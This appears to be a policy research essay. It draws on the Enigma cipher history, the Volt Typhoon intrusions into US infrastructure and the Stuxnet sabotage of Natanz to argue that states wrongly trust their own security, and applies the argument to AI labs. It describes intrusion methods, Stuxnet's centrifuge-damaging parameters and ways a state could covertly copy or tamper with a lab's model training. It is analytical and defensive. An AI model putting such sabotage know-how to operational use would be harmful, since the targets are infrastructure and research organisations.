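| A British message of 6 September described U-boats in southern waters while they were still on their way and keeping radio silence | The boats had used their radios earlier, west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
| A British submarine turned up at the refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands | One submarine was hardly a trap, and was probably checking likely supply points |
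| The British had captured a supply ship and a submarine, U-570, perhaps with their Enigma machines | The crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British order on shipping routes near St Paul Rocks seemed to reflect knowledge of German patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance, radio bearings and good British staff work could account for it |

Each explanation was plausible, and the Naval War Staff also had real evidence of Allied spies and of leaks in German headquarters. But the investigators looked for the most likely innocent cause of each case separately, so they never had to ask how likely it was that all four had innocent causes. They recommended giving fewer people access to the ciphers, and the navy restricted Triton to eight commands and six U-boat flotillas. The British could not read Triton for a year, which must have made the investigators' reasoning look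 sound, although they had not found the leak.

The doubts returned in early 1943. U-boat sweeps found no convoys on the northern routes for two and a half weeks in January. In February, the few boats that did sight convoys were mostly at the ends of their patrol lines, which suggested that the ships were steering around them. The best evidence came from the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, which was reading Allied reports estimating U-boat positions. On 18 April, one of these reports placed 20 boats in an area where Dönitz had 18.

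Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who led the inquiry, noted that the Allies' own reports credited direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. Some Allied estimates were also vague, and he argued that codebreaking would have given exact positions. Documents from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Then the Germans recovered a new kind of radar from a bomber shot down at Rotterdam on 2 February. It could find a surfaced U-boat without setting off the boat's warning receiver. Dönitz accepted all this except for "two or three doubtful cases". At the end of April he was uneasy again, because the Allies had located U-boats in a place where nobody had used a radio for several days. Soon afterwards, partly for other reasons, he replaced Maertens with Maertens's own chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel, who repeated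 that thorough investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

In August 1943 a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. According to Meyer, German military intelligence considered this agent its best in Washington. A footnote in OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, quotes the German naval staff's diary, in which the staff called the report "very improbable" but ordered another check. Meyer writes that the staff eventually admitted the enemy had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but thought this possible only if all the keys had been captured or betrayed.

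A more serious alarm followed in March 1944, after Allied forces had sunk two German supply ships a month apart in remote parts of the Indian Ocean. The captain of a U-boat that witnessed the second sinking reported that the enemy had presumably compromised the refuelling operations systematically. Within 48 hours headquarters was sending out emergency cipher settings based on crew members' names, which would have stopped someone with stolen papers but did little against codebreaking. OP-20-G later reviewed 48 refuelling meetings over seven months and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21. It thought this pattern too irregular for the Germans to draw a firm conclusion, and the German inquiry again attributed the Allies' knowledge to direction-finding and analysis of radio traffic.

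Ratcliff's *Search for Security* harshly criticizes the German investigators for using flawed methods, refusing to consider rather obvious signs, and preferring to believe in Allied agents and superior radar. *Delusions of Intelligence*, her wider study, contrasts the repeated German inquiries, which always certified the ciphers secure, with Allied success in plugging leaks. Times Higher Education's review of that book, *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), notes that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that their ciphers had been broken until the British government announced it in 1974. Ratcliff's criticism is fair, although radar, agents and direction-finding did help to sink U-boats. The investigators' worst assumption was that the Allies could do no more than Germany could. German analysts had found that Enigma would withstand any attack they knew of, and the navy took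 its own failure to break the American naval machine as a sign that Enigma was safe too.

### How the Allies found their own leak

The British made some of the same mistakes. The North African landings of November 1942 surprised the Germans, which strengthened the Admiralty's belief that its ciphers were secure. Bletchley also trusted a method of disguising code numbers even though it had broken similar systems before the war.

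According to Weapons and Warfare, the British first learned that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3 when Bletchley found evidence in Enigma messages in December 1942. The following June, Bletchley compiled *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, which includes six messages in that cipher whose contents had reached the Germans within two to twenty days. But the cipher stayed in use for about six months after the first discovery.

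*Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a chapter of the US Navy's wartime history, describes how the Americans gathered evidence of the compromise convoy by convoy. On the night of 18 February 1943, shortly after the Allies had radioed new courses to convoy ON 166, U-boat headquarters rearranged three groups of boats in less than half an hour to catch it. OP-20-G's Atlantic Section warned the commander of the US fleet but had no proof. On 14 March a group of boats had orders to wait for a convoy off Newfoundland, and six and a half hours later headquarters suddenly sent it elsewhere at high speed. The Allies had diverted the convoy the day before, and none of the boats' reports could explain the new orders.

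To prove its case, the section had to compare German orders with the Allied messages behind them, which another office held. It gained access in May, while investigating the attack on convoy HX 237. A German message gave the convoy's position on 6 May, and an escort's report in the files, sent that evening in Naval Cypher No. 3, gave a position less than two nautical miles away. In the slightly different account in Weapons and Warfare, a Lieutenant McMahan saw the files in March and found the message that had diverted a convoy. The British had also concluded that the Germans were reading the cipher, and the Allies replaced it on 10 June.

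The chapter *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* attributes the delay to a communications system so complicated that nobody seemed to know how often a message was sent, by whom or in which cipher. It also mentions a "natural reluctance" to order expensive changes without proof. Other factors slowed the remedy too. Bletchley had devised a stronger way of disguising code numbers by 1941, but the Royal Navy did not have it until mid-1943.

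The Allies were also lucky that the Germans did not strictly follow their own rules, which required anyone passing on decoded information to paraphrase it and leave out the source. OP-20-G thought that stricter obedience might have made it impossible to prove that the Germans were reading Allied codes. In May 1943, as U-boat losses mounted, headquarters sent its crews almost everything it had, exposing its best source of intelligence when the boats could no longer profit from it. The Americans counted at least 15 suspected or confirmed cases of decoded information in German messages that month, compared with 3 in April.

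The Allies also made mistakes. In March 1944 an American commander radioed an estimate of U-843's position, taken from decrypts, in a cipher the Germans could read. The estimate was very accurate, and the U-boat's captain said he had not noticed anyone observing him. But he had used his radio a few days earlier, so the Germans could still attribute the estimate to direction-finding.

### How silence becomes confidence

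A successful intruder wants to go unnoticed. The Allies usually sent aircraft to sight a U-boat or supply ship before attacking it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft rather than suspect their codes. A victim who sees no trace of an intruder concludes that its systems are safe.

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much that silence should count. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a rival has got in, and *d* the chance that the state would notice if it had. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the rival is inside even though nobody has noticed anything is

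p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

As an illustration, suppose *p* is 50% and a state finds no intrusions. If it thinks it would catch 90% of them, it concludes that the risk has fallen to about 9%. If it thinks it would catch only 20%, it concludes that the risk is still about 44%. If two rivals both believe they would catch 90% but would really catch 20%, each will put its risk at about 9% when it is about 44%.

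A second search that found nothing would lower the overconfident state's estimate of the chance of an intruder to 1%, but only if it were independent of the first. Repeating a search with the same assumptions adds very little, because it will miss the same intruder. The German inquiries came close to this, since successive investigators trusted the machine and Stummel had been chief of staff to the man he replaced.

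The same arithmetic shows how the four cases of 1941 could look harmless individually. Suppose the investigators had started with a 9% probability that the British were reading Enigma, and each case was twice as likely if they were. Any one case would raise that probability only to about 17%, which is easy to dismiss, but all four together would raise it to about 61%. The combined figure is somewhat too high because the cases were not wholly independent. Good British direction-finding, for example, could account for more than one of them.

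So a state's confidence depends heavily on *d*, which it cannot measure without knowing how many intruders it missed. The German experts in effect estimated *d* from the attacks they could imagine.

### What carries over to AI labs

Britain and Germany were already at war, so their case cannot show whether wars start when each side believes its own codes secure and the other's broken, as theories of mutual optimism might suggest. It does show how such beliefs form and how long they can last, even when people like Dönitz are looking for a leak. It also shows that false confidence can make a risky practice look acceptable. The Germans kept arranging refuelling by radio, and by August 1943 the Allies had destroyed nearly all their supply submarines. This is only one case, though, and it may not be typical. It is famous because both sides were fooled, and historians would pay less attention to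 a navy that found its leak within a week.

Several features of the wartime case could recur at AI labs. A state that had copied a lab's methods would want its own models to look independently developed, and the victim could easily find innocent explanations for the resemblance, since researchers change jobs and publish papers, and distillation can make a rival's model resemble one's own. Rebuilding a lab's security is expensive, and managers who want proof of a breach first may wait a long time. Competing companies and secretive agencies may also each hold only part of the evidence. Protection can compete with spying for equipment, too. StrategyPage's *The Enigma Traitors*, a review of Dermot Turing's book, describes how the British wanted to upgrade their army's cipher machines in North Africa but found that Bletchley's codebreakers were using dozens of the improved model.

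The naval case differs from that of AI labs in other ways. The navies mostly listened to radio signals, which leaves no trace on the victim's equipment, whereas a hacker has to enter a lab's network and may leave code or log entries behind. A lab therefore has a better chance of catching an intruder. It also has more to fear when it finds one, because the intruder might use the same access for sabotage, while reading a cipher cannot damage it. When the Allies discovered in 1943 that their code was being read, they introduced a new code book. A lab could change its passwords, but it could not take back weights that a rival had already copied.

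During the war, both navies also had frequent evidence about their ciphers, because convoys kept escaping and U-boats kept meeting destroyers in remote waters. In peacetime, a thief who only read a lab's files would leave few such hints. The government might believe the lab secure for longer than Dönitz trusted Enigma, and might discover the theft only when somebody found the intruder's software.

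## Chinese and American intrusions into critical infrastructure

In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. The group had been entering the networks of American utilities, transport operators and communications companies since mid-2021. An AI lab might one day find a similar intruder. American agencies later concluded that Volt Typhoon took little except passwords and information about how the networks worked. Like B's leaders in the invented case, they had to work out what the intruder was there to do.

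According to press reports, the United States has gained similar access in Russia, and China accuses it of doing the same in China. None of these discoveries led to fighting. They are the best available evidence of how a government reacts when it finds a rival in its networks, although none came during a military crisis between great powers.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Two states that mean each other no harm but distrust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan 2017) gives two reasons for this and explains why it is dangerous.

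One reason for these intrusions is that cyberattacks need access gained long in advance. A state can build a missile at home and choose its target later, but much of the work on a cyber weapon has to happen inside the target's network, because the attackers must learn how its machines are set up, and code written for one network rarely works on another. The Modern War Institute's review, *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, lists eight steps in an attack, from choosing a target to confirming that it worked. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015. Investigators considered the hackers' long reconnaissance a greater strength than their tools or expertise. A state that wants the option of such an attack in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

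The other reason is defensive. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the NSA broke into five computers used by a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. As Buchanan recounts, the NSA found the source code of the group's tools and information on its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use this to block attacks before they came. Its aim was to protect American networks, but a Chinese official who found the NSA on those computers would have had little reason to believe that.

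Any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony Pictures needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had. An intruder's purpose can also change, and there is some evidence that the operation behind the 2015 blackout began as espionage.

The intruder cannot easily reassure the victim. To explain itself, it would have to admit which networks it had entered, and the victim would then remove it. The victim would also have little reason to trust a promise to only keep watching, because the intruder could break it without visibly changing its behaviour.

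### Why the usual remedies work poorly

Jervis thought a security dilemma could ease if defenders had the advantage or if defensive and offensive actions could be told apart, but neither condition helps much here. Buchanan finds that senior officials in Washington and Chinese military writers mostly believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Defensive and offensive hacking operations often differ only in the operator's intention.

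Kello notes that code, unlike missiles, has almost no physical substance for inspectors to count, which makes a treaty to limit it hard to verify. Restraint is also hard to demonstrate because a rival can't observe it in secret operations. Some scholars expect democracies to have less trouble with security dilemmas because they are more open, but Buchanan replies that a democracy's misplaced confidence in its own political system could make matters worse.

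He adds two difficulties that are worse in cyberspace than elsewhere. Governments know that their rivals have powerful tools but not what the tools can do, and this partial knowledge alarms them more than full knowledge or none would. States also lack an accepted status quo, because they have not agreed on which intrusions are normal. The superpowers did reach an understanding of what nuclear weapons meant after some decades, so an unusual deployment stood out.

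His own remedies are modest. He recommends better basic defences, more trust between the strongest states, and gestures of good faith that sacrifice some advantage, such as telling software makers about flaws that a spy agency could have kept for its own use.

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, disputes part of this in Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*, a set of reviews with a reply by Buchanan. She argues that it makes no sense to ask whether cyberspace favours attack or defence, because the answer depends on which attacker faces which defender. Good management, for example, can lower an organisation's defence costs. Buchanan largely agrees, but says that what matters for a security dilemma is what policymakers believe. Paired confidence fits both points, since it consists of beliefs about two particular defenders. Leaders who accept Slayton's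 point that defences differ may simply conclude that their own are the good ones.

### What American agencies found

In May 2023 Microsoft said with medium confidence that Volt Typhoon was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On 7 February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said with high confidence, in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical systems. Volt Typhoon had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

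The agencies could not read the hackers' orders, so they inferred the purpose from three kinds of evidence:

- Many of the victims had few secrets worth stealing. Some were small organisations that provided essential services to larger ones or to important places.
- The hackers did little after they got in except renew their access. In one network they probably copied the central database of user accounts from three servers over four years.
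- They moved towards the equipment that runs physical processes. They tested whether the manufacturers' default passwords still worked on it, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to reach another.

This evidence weakens the claim that a victim cannot tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, because the American agencies confidently told the two apart. But they had months in peacetime to study many victims, and the pattern across all of them was more informative than any single intrusion. An investigator at one water company, looking at stolen passwords and a few commands typed with ordinary administrative tools, would have had much less evidence. The hackers also deleted logs selectively and, in some cases, may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid raising alarms.

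Other sources still describe the group partly as spies. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, call its work a long-running espionage campaign that analysts judged to be preparation for disrupting vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Guam has major American bases that would matter in such a conflict. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, from a journal of the American air force's Air University, interprets the campaign as a way to delay American forces and erode public confidence in the government without destroying any aircraft.

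### The record up to late 2026

In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked home and office routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic. By the time the FBI announced the operation the next month, the group was already building a replacement. On 28 October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described this replacement and named it Silent Train. The hackers link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours, then clean up and take it apart. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, so investigators have no fixed network to seize (Kapko 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*).

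Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, universities, telephone companies and water utilities. DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) adds Energy Department facilities, citing unnamed sources. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the targets cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen takes as a sign that the group wants to be able to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that his team had not seen everything. An American official who thought the end of the KV Botnet proved the problem was under control would have been wrong for almost three years, much as Dönitz was wrong to believe Enigma was secure.

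The evidence of the hackers' purpose is more mixed this time. They used Silent Train to steal data as well as to keep their access. They concentrated on the software administrators use to manage a whole network. Its built-in functions let them control computers and transfer files without having to go from machine to machine, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). American officials told McLaughlin (*A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, 2026) that the targets are useful for gathering intelligence and also for shutting off power or closing ports.

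Washington has responded to Chinese hacking more broadly mostly through courts and regulators. In August 2026 it disrupted an operation that had used hijacked devices for years against important industries and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). On 26 August, the day officials announced that disruption, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the power grid, according to the Blaze Media column *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026). In October the FBI seized seven domains that it linked to a Chinese contractor, after a magistrate judge approved the warrant (Zhang, 2026, *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*).

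### Beijing's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies that it runs Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of reports that blamed a ransomware gang for the activity and accused American agencies of inventing the Chinese connection, partly to win larger budgets.

Chinese officials were apparently less categorical in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that American officials had raised the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Chinese reply was indirect, but most of the Americans present took it as an admission, and as a warning about American support for Taiwan. Because this account depends on how the Americans interpreted ambiguous remarks, it is weaker evidence than a signed statement would be.

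If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing wanted them to know about the access, or at least saw some use in it. Chinese military writing supports this. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, an unnamed expert at China's Academy of Military Science wrote in 2016 that deterrence in cyberspace requires long peacetime preparation, including hidden entry points for later attacks. Such entry points can deter the other side only if it suspects they exist.

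### American access to Russian and Chinese networks

The United States does similar things. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, later leaked by Snowden, that told agencies to identify foreign targets and maintain the ability to attack them. It required presidential approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious retaliation, even if the operation was meant only to collect intelligence. President Trump gave the Pentagon more freedom in 2018. A former deputy head of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, said that changes in the law had also let the command prepare much more broadly to attack the country's main competitors.

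In June 2019 The New York Times reported that Cyber Command had been placing potentially crippling software inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Trump denied the story and accused the newspaper of treason. A Kremlin spokesman said the report showed that a cyberwar against Russia was hypothetically possible, but no visible crisis followed. Two years earlier, after The Washington Post reported that Obama had approved implants in Russian networks in response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, Defense One (2017) had warned that Moscow would take the implants for an offensive operation and that its defensive response would in turn threaten the United States.

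Chinese authorities have made increasingly specific accusations of their own. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Communications, finance and power networks depend on accurate time. The ministry said the NSA first exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on staff, then used stolen login details, and deployed 42 specialised hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. It alleged that the intruders also tried to reach, and could have disrupted, the ground-based system that broadcasts precise time. The American embassy did not address the charge directly and called China the most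 active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

Outsiders cannot check the ministry's account, and the ministry had an obvious motive to answer the American accusations with one of its own. Still, much like the American agencies, it treated an intruder's interest in a system that others depend on as a sign of planned sabotage.

Both governments thus say that the other side can get into their infrastructure. Xi Jinping gave a similar warning in 2016, saying that a weakness could stay hidden for years and that "we do not know who came in". This is close to the opposite of paired confidence, since on infrastructure the two states seem closer to each thinking that both sides are open to attack. So far both have held back. They may trust the security of their AI labs more than that of their water systems, but neither has an obvious reason to.

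### Why discoveries have seldom escalated

In the 2018 roundtable, Buchanan conceded that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a military strike. Israel came close to an exception in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but it was already exchanging fire with Hamas.

Incident data show the same restraint at lower levels. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, counts 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 drew a cyber response within a year, and most of the responses were mild. The count leaves out any operations or retaliation that stayed secret.

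In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of an attack on the United States, varying its effects and whether the enemy had used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyber attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. The experiment is only indirect evidence about responses to a discovered intrusion, because the respondents were members of the public judging an attack that had already happened, while leaders who find an intruder have to guess what might happen next.

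In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute the pattern to the limits of cyber operations, which are secret and technically difficult and usually do limited damage. Using them for an attack can also mean losing a source of intelligence. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer of Buchanan's book, expands on this in the roundtable, arguing that an intruder who tries sabotage and fails loses its access as well. An intruder caught only watching also loses its access, but it has not necessarily shown hostile intent and can usually get in again somewhere else. Lindsay also thinks intrusions can calm a conflict, since a state that learns from one that it would lose a war has a reason to make concessions.

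The aftermath of the KV Botnet operation fits this view. If hidden access had to be used before it was lost, Volt Typhoon had reason to use it when the FBI disrupted the botnet. The group rebuilt its relays instead. But losing relays is less serious than losing the footholds themselves, and China was not in a war in which it needed them, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis over Taiwan.

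### An asset that decides the balance of power

The same limit applies to most of the evidence. Buchanan and Cunningham found no military crisis between the United States and either China or Russia since these countries acquired serious cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. If none of Valeriano and Jensen's 272 operations led to a military strike, as Buchanan's concession implies, that would still be statistically consistent with a true rate of about 1% per operation. There is no sample of operations discovered during a crisis between nuclear powers, so no comparable rate can be calculated for them.

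Buchanan worries that officials already misread intrusions even when they are calm. In 1998, while tension with Iraq was high, American officials found hackers in the military's logistics networks and feared that Saddam Hussein was about to strike. The hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, a deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", but he was describing Russian espionage.

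Buchanan and Cunningham write that leaders who discover an intrusion during a crisis might use force because they expect the rival to cripple something important, or because they already wanted to fight and treat the intrusion as a further reason. Leaders might instead hold back because they doubt that the rival could do much damage, or because war would be worse than the damage. Anger at the discovery would make force more likely, while fear could push them towards negotiation. They may also overrate the danger if they decide without specialists who know that such intrusions are routine. Buchanan and Cunningham also found that Chinese military writers recognise how easily cyber spying becomes attack, and a 2013 textbook says that pressing a key is enough. Yet the same book describes cyber reconnaissance as unlikely to start a crisis or a war, and Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that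 China had studied this risk carefully.

The risk of escalation also depends on the target. The Lonergans expect escalation to become more plausible when a cyber operation seems to affect a state's ability to fight. Water companies and city governments do not decide the balance of power between great powers, but leaders might come to believe that an AI lab does. If they thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, an intruder in the lab building it would alarm them far more than one in a port, and past restraint would be a poor guide to their response.

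Time pressure can turn suspicion into a first strike, and an intrusion into an AI lab creates less of it than an intrusion into nuclear command systems. Those systems are the usual worst case in this literature because losing them could, within minutes, leave a state unable to retaliate. A lab that finds an intruder can disconnect its machines and investigate, and the country's armed forces are as strong as they were the day before. But the lab may have to stop training while it investigates, and leaders who believe they are in a close race could resent every week of delay, or wonder whether the delay was the intruder's purpose.

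### Copying or tampering in an AI lab

In judging Volt Typhoon's purpose, the American agencies relied heavily on its presence in places where spies had little to steal. An AI lab is full of secrets and is also worth sabotaging, so an intruder's presence there is consistent with either espionage or sabotage, and investigators have to look at what the intruder did.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | Why it is inconclusive |
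|---|---|---|
| Someone has opened the files that hold the weights, or sent out unusually large amounts of data | Copying | The same access could serve for sabotage after the theft |
| Someone has read research notes, code and messages | Copying | A saboteur also has to learn how a training run works |
| The intruder controls an account that can change training code or data | Preparation for tampering | Many staff accounts can both read and change files, so a spy who steals one gets both powers |
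| Training code or data has changed, and nobody on the staff can explain it | Tampering | Engineers make undocumented changes and mistakes |
| The intruder is in the systems that control a data centre's power or cooling | Preparation for tampering | It may be passing through, or measuring how much computing the lab does |

A data centre's cooling controls contain little that a rival developer would want, so an intruder that stayed there for months would look much like Volt Typhoon. An intruder that copied a finished model's weights and left would look like a thief. Most of what a lab is likely to find lies between these two cases, because the people who train models need wide access. An engineer who adjusts a training run has to be able to read and change the code, data and results, and anyone who steals that engineer's account can do the same.

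Espionage and sabotage also start with the same steps. A hacker has to get in, collect passwords, identify the important machines and avoid notice. According to a Chinese military text quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham, preparing an attack takes deeper reconnaissance than spying does, so a long and thorough search could suggest sabotage. But a spy trying to learn which of a lab's thousands of experiments succeeded could search just as long and thoroughly. Changes to files are also ambiguous, since spies delete logs and install software to stay hidden.

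Subtle sabotage may be harder to recognise than a blackout, because training runs fall short for many ordinary reasons and the lab might blame its own methods. After finding the intruder, the lab might instead blame the intruder for every earlier poor result. A government that had thought the lab secure would be especially prone to this mistake, because it would be reassessing the past year in a few days.

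A lab can take steps beforehand to make intrusions easier to interpret. It could separate the accounts that read weights from those that change training code, so that the accounts an intruder had compromised would help show which of these it could do. It could also keep offline copies of its code, data and intermediate models to compare with the live versions. The lab could then learn what an intruder had altered, and perhaps what it had been able to alter, but not what it meant to do next.

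## Sabotage and strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

A covert computer worm attacked machines at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s, and Israeli and American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025. This long campaign is probably the clearest case of states sabotaging a rival's strategic technology, and it also shows how Iran adapted.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Iran feeds uranium gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that it links in groups of 164, called cascades. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Newsday.

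### How Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. Most observers believe the United States and Israel built it, although neither has officially admitted doing so. The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to arrive on a removable drive, and staff may have carried it in without knowing.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the Stuxnet worm looked for a particular Siemens controller and used it to take over the devices that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. The worm then raised the motors' frequency towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. The IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, was designed to run at about 1,064 hertz, and its aluminium rotor breaks at roughly 1,400 to 1,432. About 27 days later the worm slowed the motors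 towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes, then waited another 27 days and started again. During each attack it switched off the alarms that would have alerted the operators.

By late 2007, an earlier version of Stuxnet was secretly closing valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute thinks this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators grew suspicious. In both versions, the attackers seem to have limited the damage to stay hidden.

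### What Natanz lost

IAEA cameras at Natanz recorded workers removing many crates of broken equipment. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges in about six months from late 2009, then brought in hundreds of new ones. Albright and colleagues put the loss at about 1,000, against a peak of 8,692 installed. About 10% of the plant's IR-1 centrifuges fail in an ordinary year, according to USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks*, so Natanz lost more machines in a few months than it would normally lose in a year.

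Most of the visible damage was in one section of 18 cascades. The IAEA's inspection reports, which Albright and colleagues tabulated, show how slowly it recovered:

| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum, without uranium | Idle or disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
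| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A third of the section was still idle at least seven months after the breakdown. Yet the plant increased its output of enriched uranium between November 2009 and February 2010 and held it steady for months afterwards, though it used more gas for each kilogram and produced far less than the machines were designed to. In mid-November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without explaining why, perhaps to remove the worm. By October 2011 the plant was making about 150 kg a month, but *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that it needed disproportionately more centrifuges to do so.

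### The dispute over Stuxnet's effect

American officials claimed that Stuxnet set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal. But in February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security found that the worm had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium, Dawn reports. The institute also thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total, according to the Iran Times, so losing 1,000 could have mattered more than it seemed.

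Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet at best temporarily slowed Iran's rate of uranium enrichment. The Cato Institute, which quotes him, adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have benefited Tehran.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to measure working centrifuges, which suggest a setback, or the uranium stock, which suggests almost none. The growth of the stock doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because the stock might have grown faster without the worm. It is also uncertain whether the worm caused all the breakages. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet looked for, and faulty manufacture might explain some of the losses. The worm's settings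 closely match the IR-1's design speed, which is good evidence of the worm's target but not of how many machines it broke.

Barzashka also criticises the timing. Iran was not about to make a bomb in 2009 or 2010. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* reports her view that the same attack could have given other governments valuable time if Iran had been rushing to build a weapon. Her point applies to any state with hidden access to a rival's lab, which may waste that access by using it early.

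### How Iran responded

Iran replaced the broken machines and kept expanding. By June 2025 it had installed more than 18,400 centrifuges in the underground hall at Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*. That is about twice the number before the breakages. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) describes Barzashka's view that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and so may have led Iran to improve its security.

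American officials blamed Iran for the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco's computers. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over attacks that overwhelmed American banks' websites between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts see these attacks as partly a reply to Stuxnet, though Iran also resented the sanctions on its oil and banks. Albright and colleagues had warned in December 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American infrastructure, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet.

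When rivals each believe themselves secure and the other vulnerable, conflict could start because leaders underrate their own exposure and so approve sabotage. Stuxnet gives this idea little support. The New York Times reported in 2012 that President Obama worried other countries would use the operation to justify their own attacks, but continued it anyway. He seems to have understood the risk and accepted it, perhaps because he thought the alternative was an Israeli air strike.

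Sabotage continued for years. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power there. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, suspected that the aim was to destroy the centrifuges, which can shake themselves apart if they lose power suddenly. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

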